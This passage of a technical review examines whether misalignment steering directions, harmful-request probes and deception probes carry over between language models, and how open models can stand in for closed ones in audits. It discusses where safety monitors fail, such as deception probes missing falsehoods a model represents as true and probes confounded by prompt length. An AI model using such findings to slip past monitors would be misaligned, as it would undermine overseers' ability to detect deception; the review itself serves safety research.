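| Qwen → Llama | 79 | 33 | 46 | 51 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 70 | 27 | 43 | 38 |
| Qwen → Ministral | 55 | 30 | 25 | 38 |
| Gemma → Llama | 79 | 56 | 23 | 51 |
| Gemma → Ministral | 55 | 35 | 20 | 38 |
| Ministral → Llama | 82 | 69 | 13 | 51 |

Random directions had at least half the effect of the carried direction in all six pairs, and orthogonal directions did in five. Without these controls, the recovery from Qwen to Llama (90%) and from Gemma to Qwen (113%) would count as excellent transfer.

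The exception was Gemma to Qwen, where the random direction reproduced the effect and the orthogonal one did not. This difference probably means little, because in a space of 2,000 dimensions a random direction is already almost at right angles to any other (the typical overlap is 1/√2,000, or about 2%), so the two controls are nearly the same test. Their disagreement suggests that results vary considerably from one random draw to the next.

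### Why this defeats the claim of transfer

The carried direction did change the target models' behaviour, but this counts as transfer only if the change came from information about misalignment in the source model. A random direction contains no such information, so its effect is the baseline. Suppose a target's own direction removes 50 answers with code, a carried one removes 40, and a random one of the same length removes 35. Recovery is 80% (40 of 50), but only the 5 answers beyond the random baseline could be due to what the map carried over.

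Code spillover is probably easy to disrupt in this way. Syed changed the hidden state only at the prompt's last token and in the final layer, where the change directly affects only the first token of the answer. A large change in almost any direction could make the model start with a different word, and the rest of the answer might then contain no code.

The carried directions may have been too long. A random direction as long as Llama's own misalignment direction removed at most 2 answers from Llama. A random direction as long as the one carried from Qwen was counted as reproducing half the effect, so it must have removed at least 23. Since both directions were random, the difference is most likely due to their length.

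The maps could have produced such long directions because, as Syed's formula is written, they have no offset. Without an offset, the map itself has to turn the source's average hidden state into the target's. If the source's misalignment direction overlaps with its average state, the carried direction will include part of the target's average state, which can be much longer than the difference between two averages. Reporting the lengths of the carried directions would show whether they were in fact this long.

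### Donors and receivers

The six effects were lopsided. Gemma's direction affected all three other models, but none of their directions affected Gemma. Llama's direction affected no other model, but all three of the others affected Llama. Syed therefore describes Gemma and Qwen as donors and Llama as a receiver, and recommends that auditors build their reference models from strong donors. The amount of spillover did not predict which models would be donors, since Gemma had the least.

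Since random directions had similar effects, the pattern can't show which models share a representation of misalignment. It may only reflect which maps produced long directions and which targets are easy to disrupt. Syed used the same penalty on the map's weights (λ = 1) for every source, and a fixed penalty shrinks a carried direction more when the source's hidden states have small values. The size of these values varies widely between models. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, the highest steering strength was 4,096 for Gemma 3 12B and between 13 and 77 for the other models.

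The models' roles as sources and targets also don't carry over to refusal. Armstrong and colleagues tested the standard chat versions of three of Syed's four models. With their ordinary-question map, Gemma 2 2B was the best target, and Qwen2.5 1.5B was the worst source, averaging 28% recovery.

Transfer can be lopsided even between versions of a single model. *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, an early draft, compares misaligned models that different groups fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. Directions from one group's models were 57% to 64% effective in another group's models, but only 12% to 15% effective the other way. The score divides the effect on the target model by the source model's own rise in misalignment, so a more misaligned source gets a lower score for the same effect. That could account for part of the gap.

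### Why the controls failed elsewhere

The two studies differ in at least five ways that could matter:

| Difference | Syed | Armstrong and colleagues | Could it explain the conflict? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model size | 1 to 3 billion parameters | 1 to 72 billion | Tested, and unlikely |
| Layer | Last | Usually halfway | Possibly; tested only for how well maps fit |
| Texts behind the map | 115 prompts | 5,400 questions, with or without requests | Probably; tested only for other directions |
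| Behaviour | Removing code | Adding or removing refusal | Possibly; not tested |
| Push | As long as the carried direction, at one token | A set share of the hidden state's usual length, at every token | Possibly; not tested |

Small model size alone does not explain the failure. The two smallest targets for refusal, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, recovered 97% and 102% once the map's data included harmful and harmless requests.

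Syed used the last layer and only 115 prompts, and maps fit poorly at that layer when there are few prompts. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps on 600 varied questions, R² averaged 0.27 halfway through the models but only 0.03 at the last layer. With 5,400 questions, the averages rose to 0.47 and 0.34. Transfer can still work at a late layer, though. Bonás and colleagues carried their tool-calling direction into the second-to-last layer of Llama 3.1 70B, where it had a large effect and random directions had very little.

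The kind of hidden states used to fit the map may matter more than the number of prompts. As the refusal results showed, a map can carry over a direction only if the data used to fit it vary along that direction. Syed's direction separates two versions of a model, and in Gemma the gap between the versions was 614 times the typical spread among prompts. If Syed fitted each map on one version only, the data hardly varied along the direction and so contained almost no information about where the map should send it. The paper describes the data as "aligned activations", which could mean hidden states from the original models or just paired hidden states.

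Disruption also affects the measures differently. A random push is unlikely to produce the stock phrases that Armstrong and colleagues counted as refusals. Random directions sent through the map never raised refusals above 4%, even when the push was 1.2 times as long as a typical hidden state. Syed counted the disappearance of code, which a disruptive push can easily cause.

Removing a behaviour can still depend on which direction is used. In *VERS*, the direction that makes reasoning models express less doubt cut token use by 30% to 35% in three larger Qwen models, while a random direction sent through the same maps made their output longer.

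The cleanest way to resolve the conflicting results would be to transfer refusal and misalignment directions between the same models, using the same layer, the same data to fit the map between models, and steering vectors of the same length. If only the refusal direction beat its controls, the conflict would be due to the difference between the two behaviours.

### Small siblings steering large ones

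Random directions are an easy control to beat. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that their models' hidden states, which have thousands of dimensions, vary as if they had only 18 to 24. A random direction lies mostly outside those few dimensions, while a fitted map builds its output from the target model's hidden states. A direction carried over by the map could therefore beat a random one just by pointing where the target's hidden states normally vary.

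In Bonás and colleagues' October 2026 study of tool-calling models, for example, the carried direction in Llama 3.1 70B easily beat random directions. It did not beat a direction built from the hidden states of real prompts with shuffled labels.

To build the directions they transferred, the researchers gave each request four times to the smaller model in each of three families and counted how often it proposed a harmful action. They weighted the request's hidden state by that rate minus the average rate. If the average was 25%, a request that led to harm in two of four tries got a weight of +0.25, and one that never did got −0.25. They then averaged the weighted hidden states within each of five languages and added the five averages.

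Transferring a direction from a smaller model could be useful when a large model rarely misbehaves. In the tests used to choose a layer in Qwen3.5 27B, the model gave only four harmful responses, all to closely related scenarios. Its own direction may have been poor because there were so few failures to derive it from, which could be why the direction from a smaller model in the same family worked so much better.

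The interventions did little damage to ordinary tool use, changing accuracy by −2.8 to +1.2 points. The size of the safety effects is less certain, because language models judged whether an action was harmful and no human checked their judgments. In an audit of Llama 3.1 70B's responses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.5 disagreed on 59% of 952 cases. Reversing the carried direction reduced harmful proposals by 12 to 39 points, depending on the judge.

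Both models in each of the three pairs came from the same family, so the study doesn't show whether the method would work between families. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) suggests transfer between families could be harder. Its refusal direction from Llama 3.2 1B worked far better in two larger Llama models than in Qwen2.5 1.5B. For refusal, Armstrong and colleagues found only a small gap between related and unrelated pairs, so the importance of family may depend on the method.

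### Picking the best strength

Agarwal's 2026 study needs a control for another reason. Carried directions had a small, non-significant advantage in that study (71.0%, against 68.0% for the targets' own directions and 65.7% for a baseline). *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* reports those rates at the best positive steering strength for each pair. Trying several strengths and keeping the best raises the success rate even for a direction that does nothing. If each attempt looks successful half of the time by chance, and the attempts are independent, the best of two will look successful 75% of the time and the best of four 94%. Agarwal had between one and four usable strengths, depending on the model and method.

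At a single fixed strength, the average effect of the carried-over directions was −0.004, practically zero, so the 71.0% rate is compatible with no transfer. Testing random directions with the same choice of strengths would show how much of the 71.0% comes from picking the best result.

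## Safety probes read in a second model

Random directions worked as well as the ones Syed transferred because steering disturbs the target model, and many disturbances can keep code out of an answer. A probe only reads hidden states, so it cannot succeed by disturbing the model. But both models receive the same prompts, so a probe that has only learned which words are common in harmful prompts will seem to transfer.

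### From a base model to its successors

Probes should transfer most easily between a base model, trained only to predict text, and the models developers make by training it further. These models start from the base model's parameters, so their hidden states start out in the same coordinates, and researchers can copy a probe without fitting a map between the two models.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos trained the probes to detect harmful requests using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in killing a computer process and killing a person. Each probe was then applied unchanged, at the same layer, to the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and to a reasoning model distilled by DeepSeek.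 DeepSeek had made the reasoning model by training the same base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model.

The table gives each probe's AUROC on types of prompt it wasn't trained on. AUROC here is the probability that the probe scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one. Rotation is the angle between the base model's safety direction and the successor's. Each model's safety direction runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

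| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Base probe on base model | Base probe on successor | Successor's own probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
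| Qwen2.5 14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The probes worked about as well on the successors as on the base models, including on OR-Bench, a separate benchmark, where the AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

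Tsatsos concludes that the angle poorly predicted whether a probe still worked. An auditor who saw a rotation of 35° and retrained the probe would have gained little, since the largest loss in the table is 0.011. The angle may still be slightly informative, because probes tended to improve when the rotation was small and get worse when it was large. The correlation is about −0.78 on XSTest but only −0.37 on OR-Bench, and the sample of eight successors from four base models is too small to establish whether the angle is informative.

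Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated them about as much as the safety directions.

### How a probe survives a rotation

A linear probe computes a score

w·x + b

from a hidden state x, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The score depends only on how far x lies along w, so any movement at right angles to w leaves it unchanged.

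For example, suppose the average unsafe prompt is at (2, 0) in the base model and the average safe one is at (−2, 0). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 gives them scores of 2 and −2. If further training moves the averages to (2, 1.15) and (−2, −1.15), the safety direction rotates by 30°, but the scores are still 2 and −2.

The old probe is no longer the best one, because a new probe could also use the second number. The averages are now about 4.6 apart, but the old probe detects only 4 of that. If the prompts in each group are spread equally in every direction, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between the groups in the successor, which is 87% at 30°. This fits the table, where the successors' own probes did better than the copied ones in all eight cases.

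In the distilled models, the copied probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles. This may be because some of the rotation lies along axes on which prompts vary widely for reasons unrelated to harm. If the second number in the example had three times the spread of the first, even the best probe would gain little from it, and the old probe would keep 98% of the separation. This explanation is tentative because the pattern comes from four models and did not hold consistently for the instruction-tuned ones.

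AUROC also makes such losses look small. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of equal width, then

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where d′ is the gap between the two averages divided by the spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At an AUROC of 0.93, losing 12% of the separation lowers the AUROC only to 0.90.

Whether a probe works in a second model seems to depend on whether the two models share a base model. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The detectors in that work generalised between models built from the same base, but not between models built from different bases.

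Probes may also transfer less well from a chat model back to its base. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), probes trained to recognise harmful responses in chat versions of Mistral and Llama had AUROCs of only 0.717 and 0.700 on the base models. The paper attributes this to safety training amplifying a signal that partly exists beforehand.

The same paper compared the probes' weights across four model families and found cosine similarities below 0.02. Without a map between the models, even two directions for the same concept would be about as dissimilar as random ones, so this result is not evidence against a shared representation.

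### Harm or the appearance of harm?

Tsatsos trained classifiers on only the text of the prompts to check whether the probes were just detecting words. The best classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench it scored 0.640, barely below the weakest of the four base probes, from Llama, which scored 0.669. The other three scored 0.702, 0.747 and 0.840.

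At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's benign but alarming prompts in the base models, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% in the distilled models. AUROC does not detect this kind of change because it measures only whether unsafe prompts score higher than safe ones, and that ranking can stay the same when all the scores rise.

Changing the prompts caused an even larger problem. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench. Anyone reusing a probe therefore needs some labelled examples from the new setting to choose a threshold, even if the probe needs no retraining.

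### A deception probe that crosses families

Copying a probe unchanged is not an option between families, whose coordinates differ. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, got around this without fitting a map. Nyoma ran every model on the same 48 neutral prompts, called anchors, and described each new hidden state x by its cosine similarity to the hidden states of the anchors:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, a₄₈))

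This code has 48 numbers in every model, and rotating the model's hidden states does not change it. For example, with anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), a hidden state of (3, 4) has the code (0.6, 0.8). Rotating everything by 90 degrees moves the anchors to (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the hidden state to (−4, 3), but the code is still (0.6, 0.8). Stretching one axis would change the code, so the method works only if the angles between hidden states are already similar across the models.

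Nyoma tested three small models, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2 1.7B, on 24 facts. Each model either answered a plain question honestly or followed an instruction to give a false answer as part of a fiction game. Nyoma then trained a probe on one model's codes and tested how well it separated lies from honest answers in another model. Across the six ordered pairs of models, the AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, with a mean of 0.933.

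These prompts differed in more than honesty, so a probe could have scored just as well by detecting that the model was playing a game or that the prompt was long. In the first of two checks, Nyoma trained probes on lies from the fiction game and tested them on lies from a bluffing game, or the reverse. Between families, the mean AUROC fell to 0.821, still well above chance.

The second check added filler to the honest prompts until they were as long as the others. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer in the pairs with Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Chance is 0.5, so a score near 0 means that the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. The filler had an unusually strong effect on Phi-3, and Nyoma could not tell whether the original result had depended on length or the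 filler itself had caused the failure.

Nyoma describes the transfer between model families as real but partly confounded by the structure of the prompts. A better control would have the models play the same game while telling the truth, so that the instructions differ only in whether they call for lying.

Even a deception probe that transferred cleanly to a second model would miss falsehoods that the model represents as true. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) points out that these probes depend on a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it outputs, and in such cases there is no conflict.

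*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) is a larger study that used the same kind of coding on tasks where a difference in template is less of a concern. It joined the hidden states from all layers before measuring their angles to 300 or 600 anchors, so there was no need to guess which layers correspond. On average across the tasks, probes carried over from another model kept at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own anchored probe.

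Bakker and Louizos tested safety probes on six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The probes predicted whether Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, would label a model's answer unsafe. For each target model, they chose the probe that worked best on the other models, without using labels from the target. The chosen probes had an AUROC of 0.864 on one set of prompts and 0.836 on another, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for the targets' own anchored probes.

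Transfer was much weaker for predicting the correct answers to TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. Probes carried over from another model averaged 0.725, compared with 0.891 for the targets' own probes. The information was easy to read in each target, but the carried probes often read it badly. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the carried probes did almost as well as the targets' own (0.959 compared with 0.962).

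### Why probes and steering directions need different rules

With a fitted map, the way to carry a direction depends on what it is for. Let h_A and h_B be the hidden states of models A and B for the same text, and let M be a matrix that maps A's states to B's:

h_B ≈ M·h_A + b

A steering direction δ is a difference between two hidden states, so the offset b cancels, as in the stitching experiments. The corresponding direction in the second model is Mδ.

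A probe turns a hidden state into a score. To use A's probe w in B, one has to start from B's hidden state and work out what A's would have been. That takes a map in the opposite direction, h_A ≈ N·h_B + c. Putting this into the score gives

w·h_A ≈ w·(N·h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

The carried probe is therefore Nᵀw. The last term is a constant that shifts every score equally, so it affects the threshold but not the AUROC.

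The two rules give the same result if the models differ only by a rotation, because the transpose of a rotation is its inverse. The rules give different results when one model stretches an axis relative to the other. If the first number in a state is ten times as large in B as in A and the second is the same, a steering direction of (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), but a probe with weights (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1). The probe gives A's state (2, 3) a score of 5. The matching state in B is (20, 3), and the converted probe also gives it 0.1 × 20 + 3 = 5. Converting the probe with the steering rule would give a score of 10 × 20 + 3 = 203, nearly all of it from the first number.

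*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, by Sadeghi and Becker, shows how much the choice of rule matters in practice. The hidden states of Gemma 3 12B are about 1,000 times as long as those of Qwen3.5 9B and about 4,000 times as long as those of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes carried into Gemma by the probe rule kept 86% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes, while those carried by the steering rule kept between −10% and 17%. Steering directions carried from Gemma by the steering rule had 62% to 81% of the effect of the target model's own direction, but almost none when carried by the probe rule. Someone who used the wrong rule could easily conclude that the models shared nothing.

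### Did probes carry over better?

Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes and steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment between all six ordered pairs of models, making 12 comparisons. Probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC. Steering kept a smaller share of its effect than probes did in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

By the standards Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, this is only a tendency, not a firm result. They counted 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak. One comparison showed strong sharing for probes and weak sharing for steering, two showed strong sharing for both, and nine were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between 50% and 80%. All 12 comparisons come from the same three models, so one unusual model could affect many of them.

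The two percentages measure different things, and AUROC again overstates how well the probes carried over. The targets' own probes scored 0.96 to 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. When a target's own probe scores 0.97, a carried probe can lose a third of that separation and still keep about 84% of the above-chance AUROC. Measured by separation, the carried probes kept 65% to 79% and beat steering in nine comparisons instead of 11.

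A third concept, whether a model is unlikely to answer a factual question correctly, provides better support. The targets' own probes were further below the maximum score for this concept. Carried probes did better than carried steering directions in all six pairs. The probes kept 82% to 92% of the separation, while the steering directions kept 30% to 79% of their effect on how often the model answered that it didn't know.

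One likely reason is that a probe can use information the target model doesn't use, while steering has to change something that affects the later layers.

Here too, the angle between directions did not predict transfer well. The sentiment directions carried into Gemma from Llama and Qwen were roughly perpendicular to Gemma's own (cosines of −0.17 and −0.02), but they still had 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Gemma's own direction was nearly useless as a probe (an AUROC of 0.63), which suggests that most of its length had little to do with sentiment. The carried directions could therefore share its sentiment-related part and differ in the rest.

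*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) makes a similar point about monitors transferred between models. The structure that the probe can read has to match, but the rest of the hidden state can differ. The angle between two whole directions depends on both parts.

### What an auditor and a closed lab could do

The anchor method uses no labels from the target model and no fitted map, but even it requires the target's hidden states for the anchors and for every text it checks. An outside auditor therefore cannot use it on a closed model.

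The auditor can instead run the probe in the open-weight model, on the same prompts that go to the closed one. This makes sense for detecting harmful requests, because whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on which model reads it. The open-weight model is then just a text classifier, and the auditor should compare it with simpler ones. Using the open-weight model makes much less sense for detecting deception, because its hidden states might show that it represents the closed model's answer as false, but not whether the closed model also represented it as false.

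Token probabilities may offer a way to probe models whose hidden states are unavailable. In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a detector for one class of malicious request that uses these probabilities instead of hidden states. They add a fixed sentence after the request, record the probability the model gives each token in that sentence, and use a very small network to turn those probabilities into a risk score. On 11 open-weight models, detectors tested on the same model they were trained on had an AUROC of at least 0.94, even for unfamiliar attacks.

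Detectors were less reliable when transferred to other models. In selected pairs from the same family, the AUROC was 0.87 to 0.97. In other pairs, it ranged from excellent to chance and could depend on which model the detector came from. A detector from Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.926 on Llama 3.1 8B, but one from Llama scored only 0.683 on Qwen. Part of the problem may be that Zhang and colleagues matched the probabilities by token position, although the models split the fixed sentence into tokens differently.

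They tested no closed models, and most interfaces would not return the probabilities the detector needs, which are for a sentence that the tester supplies. Google's option, for instance, returns probabilities only for the model's own answer.

A closed lab can read its own model's hidden states, so it could use an outside probe straight away, though it has little reason to do so for harmful requests because a few hundred labelled prompts are enough to train its own. A transferred probe would be more useful for behaviour that is hard to label, such as deception, but there the evidence of transfer is also hardest to separate from the effects of the prompts. Reusing a probe within the lab is more practical. Tsatsos's results suggest that a lab could keep a probe through several rounds of training on one base model if it checks the threshold after each round.

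An auditor could also work with the lab by giving it a frozen probe, its anchors and a set of test prompts, while keeping the labels. The lab would run the prompts through its model, apply the probe and return only the scores. The auditor could then measure how well the probe carried over without seeing the model's weights or hidden states.

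## Open models as stand-ins for closed ones: a test on eleven models

Outsiders can test explanations of which part of a prompt led to a closed model's answer without the lab's help, as long as the model returns token probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues at Meta deleted sentences from prompts to measure how well such explanations from one model hold in another. On true-or-false questions, the sentence-by-sentence effects of deletion in an open-weight model typically accounted for about 40% of the variation in the effects in a closed one.

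### One number from inside a closed model

Let z be a model's final hidden state and uₜ the output vector that the model compares with it to score token t. The log-probability of "true" is then

log P(true) = z·u_true − log Σₜ exp(z·uₜ)

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels when one subtracts the log-probability of "false":

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false) = z·(u_true − u_false) = z·v

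This difference ℓ, called the log-odds, measures how far the hidden state lies along the direction v, which separates the two answers. For example, if z is (2, 1), u_true is (3, 1) and u_false is (1, 2), then v is (2, −1) and ℓ is 4 − 1 = 3. "True" is then about 20 times as likely as "false". An outsider who receives the two log-probabilities can subtract them to get 3 without knowing z or v.

Rotating a model's hidden states and output vectors together leaves the log-odds ℓ unchanged, so researchers can compare ℓ across two models without fitting a map between their hidden states. But ℓ summarizes a hidden state of thousands of numbers in just one.

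Chlenski and colleagues added up the probabilities of nine ways of writing each answer, such as "True" and "TRUE". This makes the formula an approximation, but the result was very close to the single-token version.

### Four kinds of fidelity

Surrogate fidelity is how well a measurement on one model predicts the same measurement on another. The study mostly scores it with r², the squared correlation, which runs from 0 to 1.

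Prediction fidelity compares the two models' log-odds on the same prompts. (It equals CKA computed on this one number instead of the whole hidden state.) Attribution fidelity compares the effects of deletions. If x is the prompt and x₋ᵢ is the prompt without sentence i, the sentence's attribution is

aᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x₋ᵢ)

and the score is the r² between the two models' attributions over all sentences in all prompts.

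Mechanistic fidelity compares an internal signal across the two models, such as how far a deletion moves the hidden state, so it requires access to both models' internals. Cross-level fidelity measures how well an internal signal in the source predicts attributions in the target. It requires internal access only to the source, so researchers can measure it on a closed target.

As a toy example, suppose a passage has three sentences. A bridge opened in 1932, cyclists may use its western lane, and the toll for bicycles is one dollar. The question is whether people can cycle across the bridge. Two models might have these log-odds for "true":

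| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full passage | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Without the opening date | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Without the cycle lane | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Without the toll | 3.5 | 1.0 |

Both models answer "true" with the same confidence, but their attributions are (0, 5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1, 3). Model A relies on the cycle lane so heavily that its answer flips without it, while model B relies mostly on the toll. The r² between the attributions is only 0.06.

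An attribution depends on how far and in which direction the deletion moves the hidden state. With v = (2, −1), a move of (2, −1) changes the log-odds by 5, while an equally long move of (1, 2) changes them by 0. A deletion could therefore move two models' hidden states equally far but change their log-odds by very different amounts.

### Agreement between open and closed models

The researchers counted five of the eleven models as open: four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. They accessed the other six through APIs and counted them as closed. Three of those six, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, were closed. The other three were larger Llama models with public weights, which the researchers treated as closed because they lacked the capacity to run them. Half of the 30 "open–closed" pairs therefore include no closed model.

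The main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a short passage. For the open–closed pairs, the median prediction fidelity was 0.669 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.404. For all 55 pairs, the medians were 0.718 and 0.451. Across all pairs, model family made little difference to attribution fidelity, which was 0.489 within families and 0.439 between them.

Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered attribution fidelity to 0.168 across all pairs, while prediction fidelity was 0.719. The drop was just as large between the open-weight models, which give the same output every time, so random variation between runs does not explain it. Explanations that name a sentence therefore carry over better than those that name a word.

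Agreement also depended on the task. On WinoGrande, where a model fills in a blank with one of two options, the median open–closed agreement was only 0.198 for prediction and 0.128 for attribution.

### How much agreement was possible?

Two models' attributions can partly agree even if the models interpret the passage differently. For example, deleting the question makes any model less sure of its answer. To estimate how much such effects contribute, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among parts of prompts that had the same role and position, the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. The r² between the two models' attributions was 0.175 with shuffling and 0.451 without it.

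Nearly all of this floor came from deleting the question. Counting only sentences in the passage lowered the floor to 0.017, while the observed agreement was 0.404 across all pairs and 0.365 for open–closed pairs. So most of the agreement concerns the passage's content.

The ceiling on r² is below 1 because some closed models give slightly different probabilities on each run. Attributions from two runs of GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.953, and those from two runs of GPT-4.1 had a correlation of 0.958. The ceiling for this pair of models is the product, 0.913, and every other pair had a higher ceiling. Correcting each pair for its ceiling raised the median r² only from 0.451 to 0.455, so most of the disagreement between models does not come from variation between runs.

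The closed models also changed over time. Gemini gave identical results in five repeat runs, but those results correlated at only 0.925 with its results from about two months earlier. These scores, like attack success rates, should therefore be reported with the date of the test.

### Holding the correct answer fixed

Much of the gap between prediction and attribution fidelity comes from the way prediction fidelity pools true and false questions. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that models often reach the same answer for different reasons.

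Suppose half of the questions are true and half are false. Each model's log-odds are +5 on true questions and −5 on false ones, plus noise with a standard deviation of 2 that is independent between models. The models have only the correct answers in common, yet the r² between two models' log-odds is (25/29)², or 0.74, across all questions and 0 among the true questions alone.

Attributions avoid most of this problem because each compares a model with itself on the same question. Chlenski and colleagues therefore recalculated both scores with the correct answer held fixed. For the open–closed pairs, the medians were:

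| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| Correct answer is true | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| Correct answer is false | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| True, and both models right | 0.188 | 0.533 |
| False, and both models right | 0.150 | 0.489 |

The gap nearly disappears when the correct answer is held fixed. It reverses when the comparison is also limited to questions that both models answer correctly, and the models then agree more on which sentences mattered than on confidence. Part of the reversal may be an artefact, because this restriction removes much of the variation in the models' log-odds, which tends to lower the correlation.

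Chlenski and colleagues changed their conclusion accordingly. In their abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, they wrote that prediction fidelity "substantially overstates" agreement on behaviour. In the abstract of the November 2026 version, they add that the gap narrows, and can reverse, once the correct answer is held fixed. The weaker claim that two models often weigh the evidence differently still holds, because attribution fidelity is about 0.5 when both models are right, far below the ceiling.

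Prediction fidelity remains a good way to choose a stand-in. Across the 55 pairs, it had a rank correlation of 0.94 with attribution fidelity. An auditor with several open-weight models could therefore compare their answers with the closed model's and use the best match to study which sentences matter.

The evidence on CKA is less clear. Among the ten pairs of open-weight models, CKA rose with prediction fidelity but fell as attribution fidelity rose. Since the two kinds of fidelity rise together, the second comparison probably used the CKA of the changes caused by deletions rather than of the hidden states. Either way, ten pairs drawn from five models, four of them versions of Qwen, are too few to settle whether CKA helps.

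### Shared signals that explain little

The internal signals that matched best between models were poor guides to which sentences mattered. One was attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. The table shows how well each signal matched between open-weight models, and how well it predicted attributions in any other model, open or closed:

| Signal in the source | Match between open models | Predicts attribution | Predicts size of attribution only |
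| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average attention to the sentence | 0.904 | 0.002 | 0.199 |
| Distance the hidden state moves | 0.843 | – | 0.108 |
| How well the move lines up with v | 0.201 | 0.257 | – |

Attention is never negative, so it could not show whether a sentence supports "true" or "false". It gave some indication of how much a sentence matters, but partly because models attend strongly to the question, and deleting the question has the largest effect.

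Chlenski and colleagues call this pattern an access-validity inversion, because signals that require access to a model's internals explained its behaviour less well than deletions anyone can make. Usama and Chang found a similar pattern with probes, which detected information about correctness that had little effect on the answers.

The pattern is weaker for sentences in the passage. Deleting part of the system prompt moves the hidden state far in every model but barely affects the answer, which raises the match between models and lowers the predictive value. When the researchers left such parts out, the match for distance fell to 0.599, but distance predicted 0.425 of the size of another model's attributions. The distance a deletion moves an open model's hidden state is therefore a useful clue to how much that sentence matters in a closed model, but not to which answer it supports.

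They also traced attribution fidelity through the layers of the five open-weight models by measuring each layer's hidden state along v. Fidelity stayed below about 0.08 for the first half of the layers, then rose to about 0.40 at the end. With random directions in place of v, it ended at only 0.11. Agreement about the answer therefore appeared in the late layers, where Usama and Chang found that overall similarity fell. The two results are compatible because hidden states can differ in most directions and still match along the one that decides the answer. But v comes from the output vectors, so it may miss information that earlier layers store in another form.

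### When an open model explained GPT-4o

Average scores hide large differences between prompts, so Chlenski and colleagues looked more closely at Qwen2.5 14B as a stand-in for GPT-4o. They ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence in the passage. In the top third, the sentence that most influenced Qwen also most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the other two-thirds.

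In the top third, picking a sentence at random would match 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question would match 63%. Much of the 82% therefore reflects evidence that is easy to spot without a model. Qwen still did about as well as another closed or hosted model would have. Pairs of the six models reached through interfaces agreed on the top sentence 78% of the time on the same prompts.

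The ranking uses only the open-weight model, so an auditor can tell in advance where that model's explanations are more likely to hold. The ranking also worked for the other targets (76% to 86% in the top third, against 43% to 53% in the rest) and with Llama 3.1 8B as the stand-in. Ranking prompts by the stand-in's confidence didn't help, because a model can be very sure of an answer that doesn't depend on any single sentence.

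The method worked much better for "true" answers than for "false" ones. A passage usually states a true answer in one sentence, but a false answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, so there is no sentence to delete.

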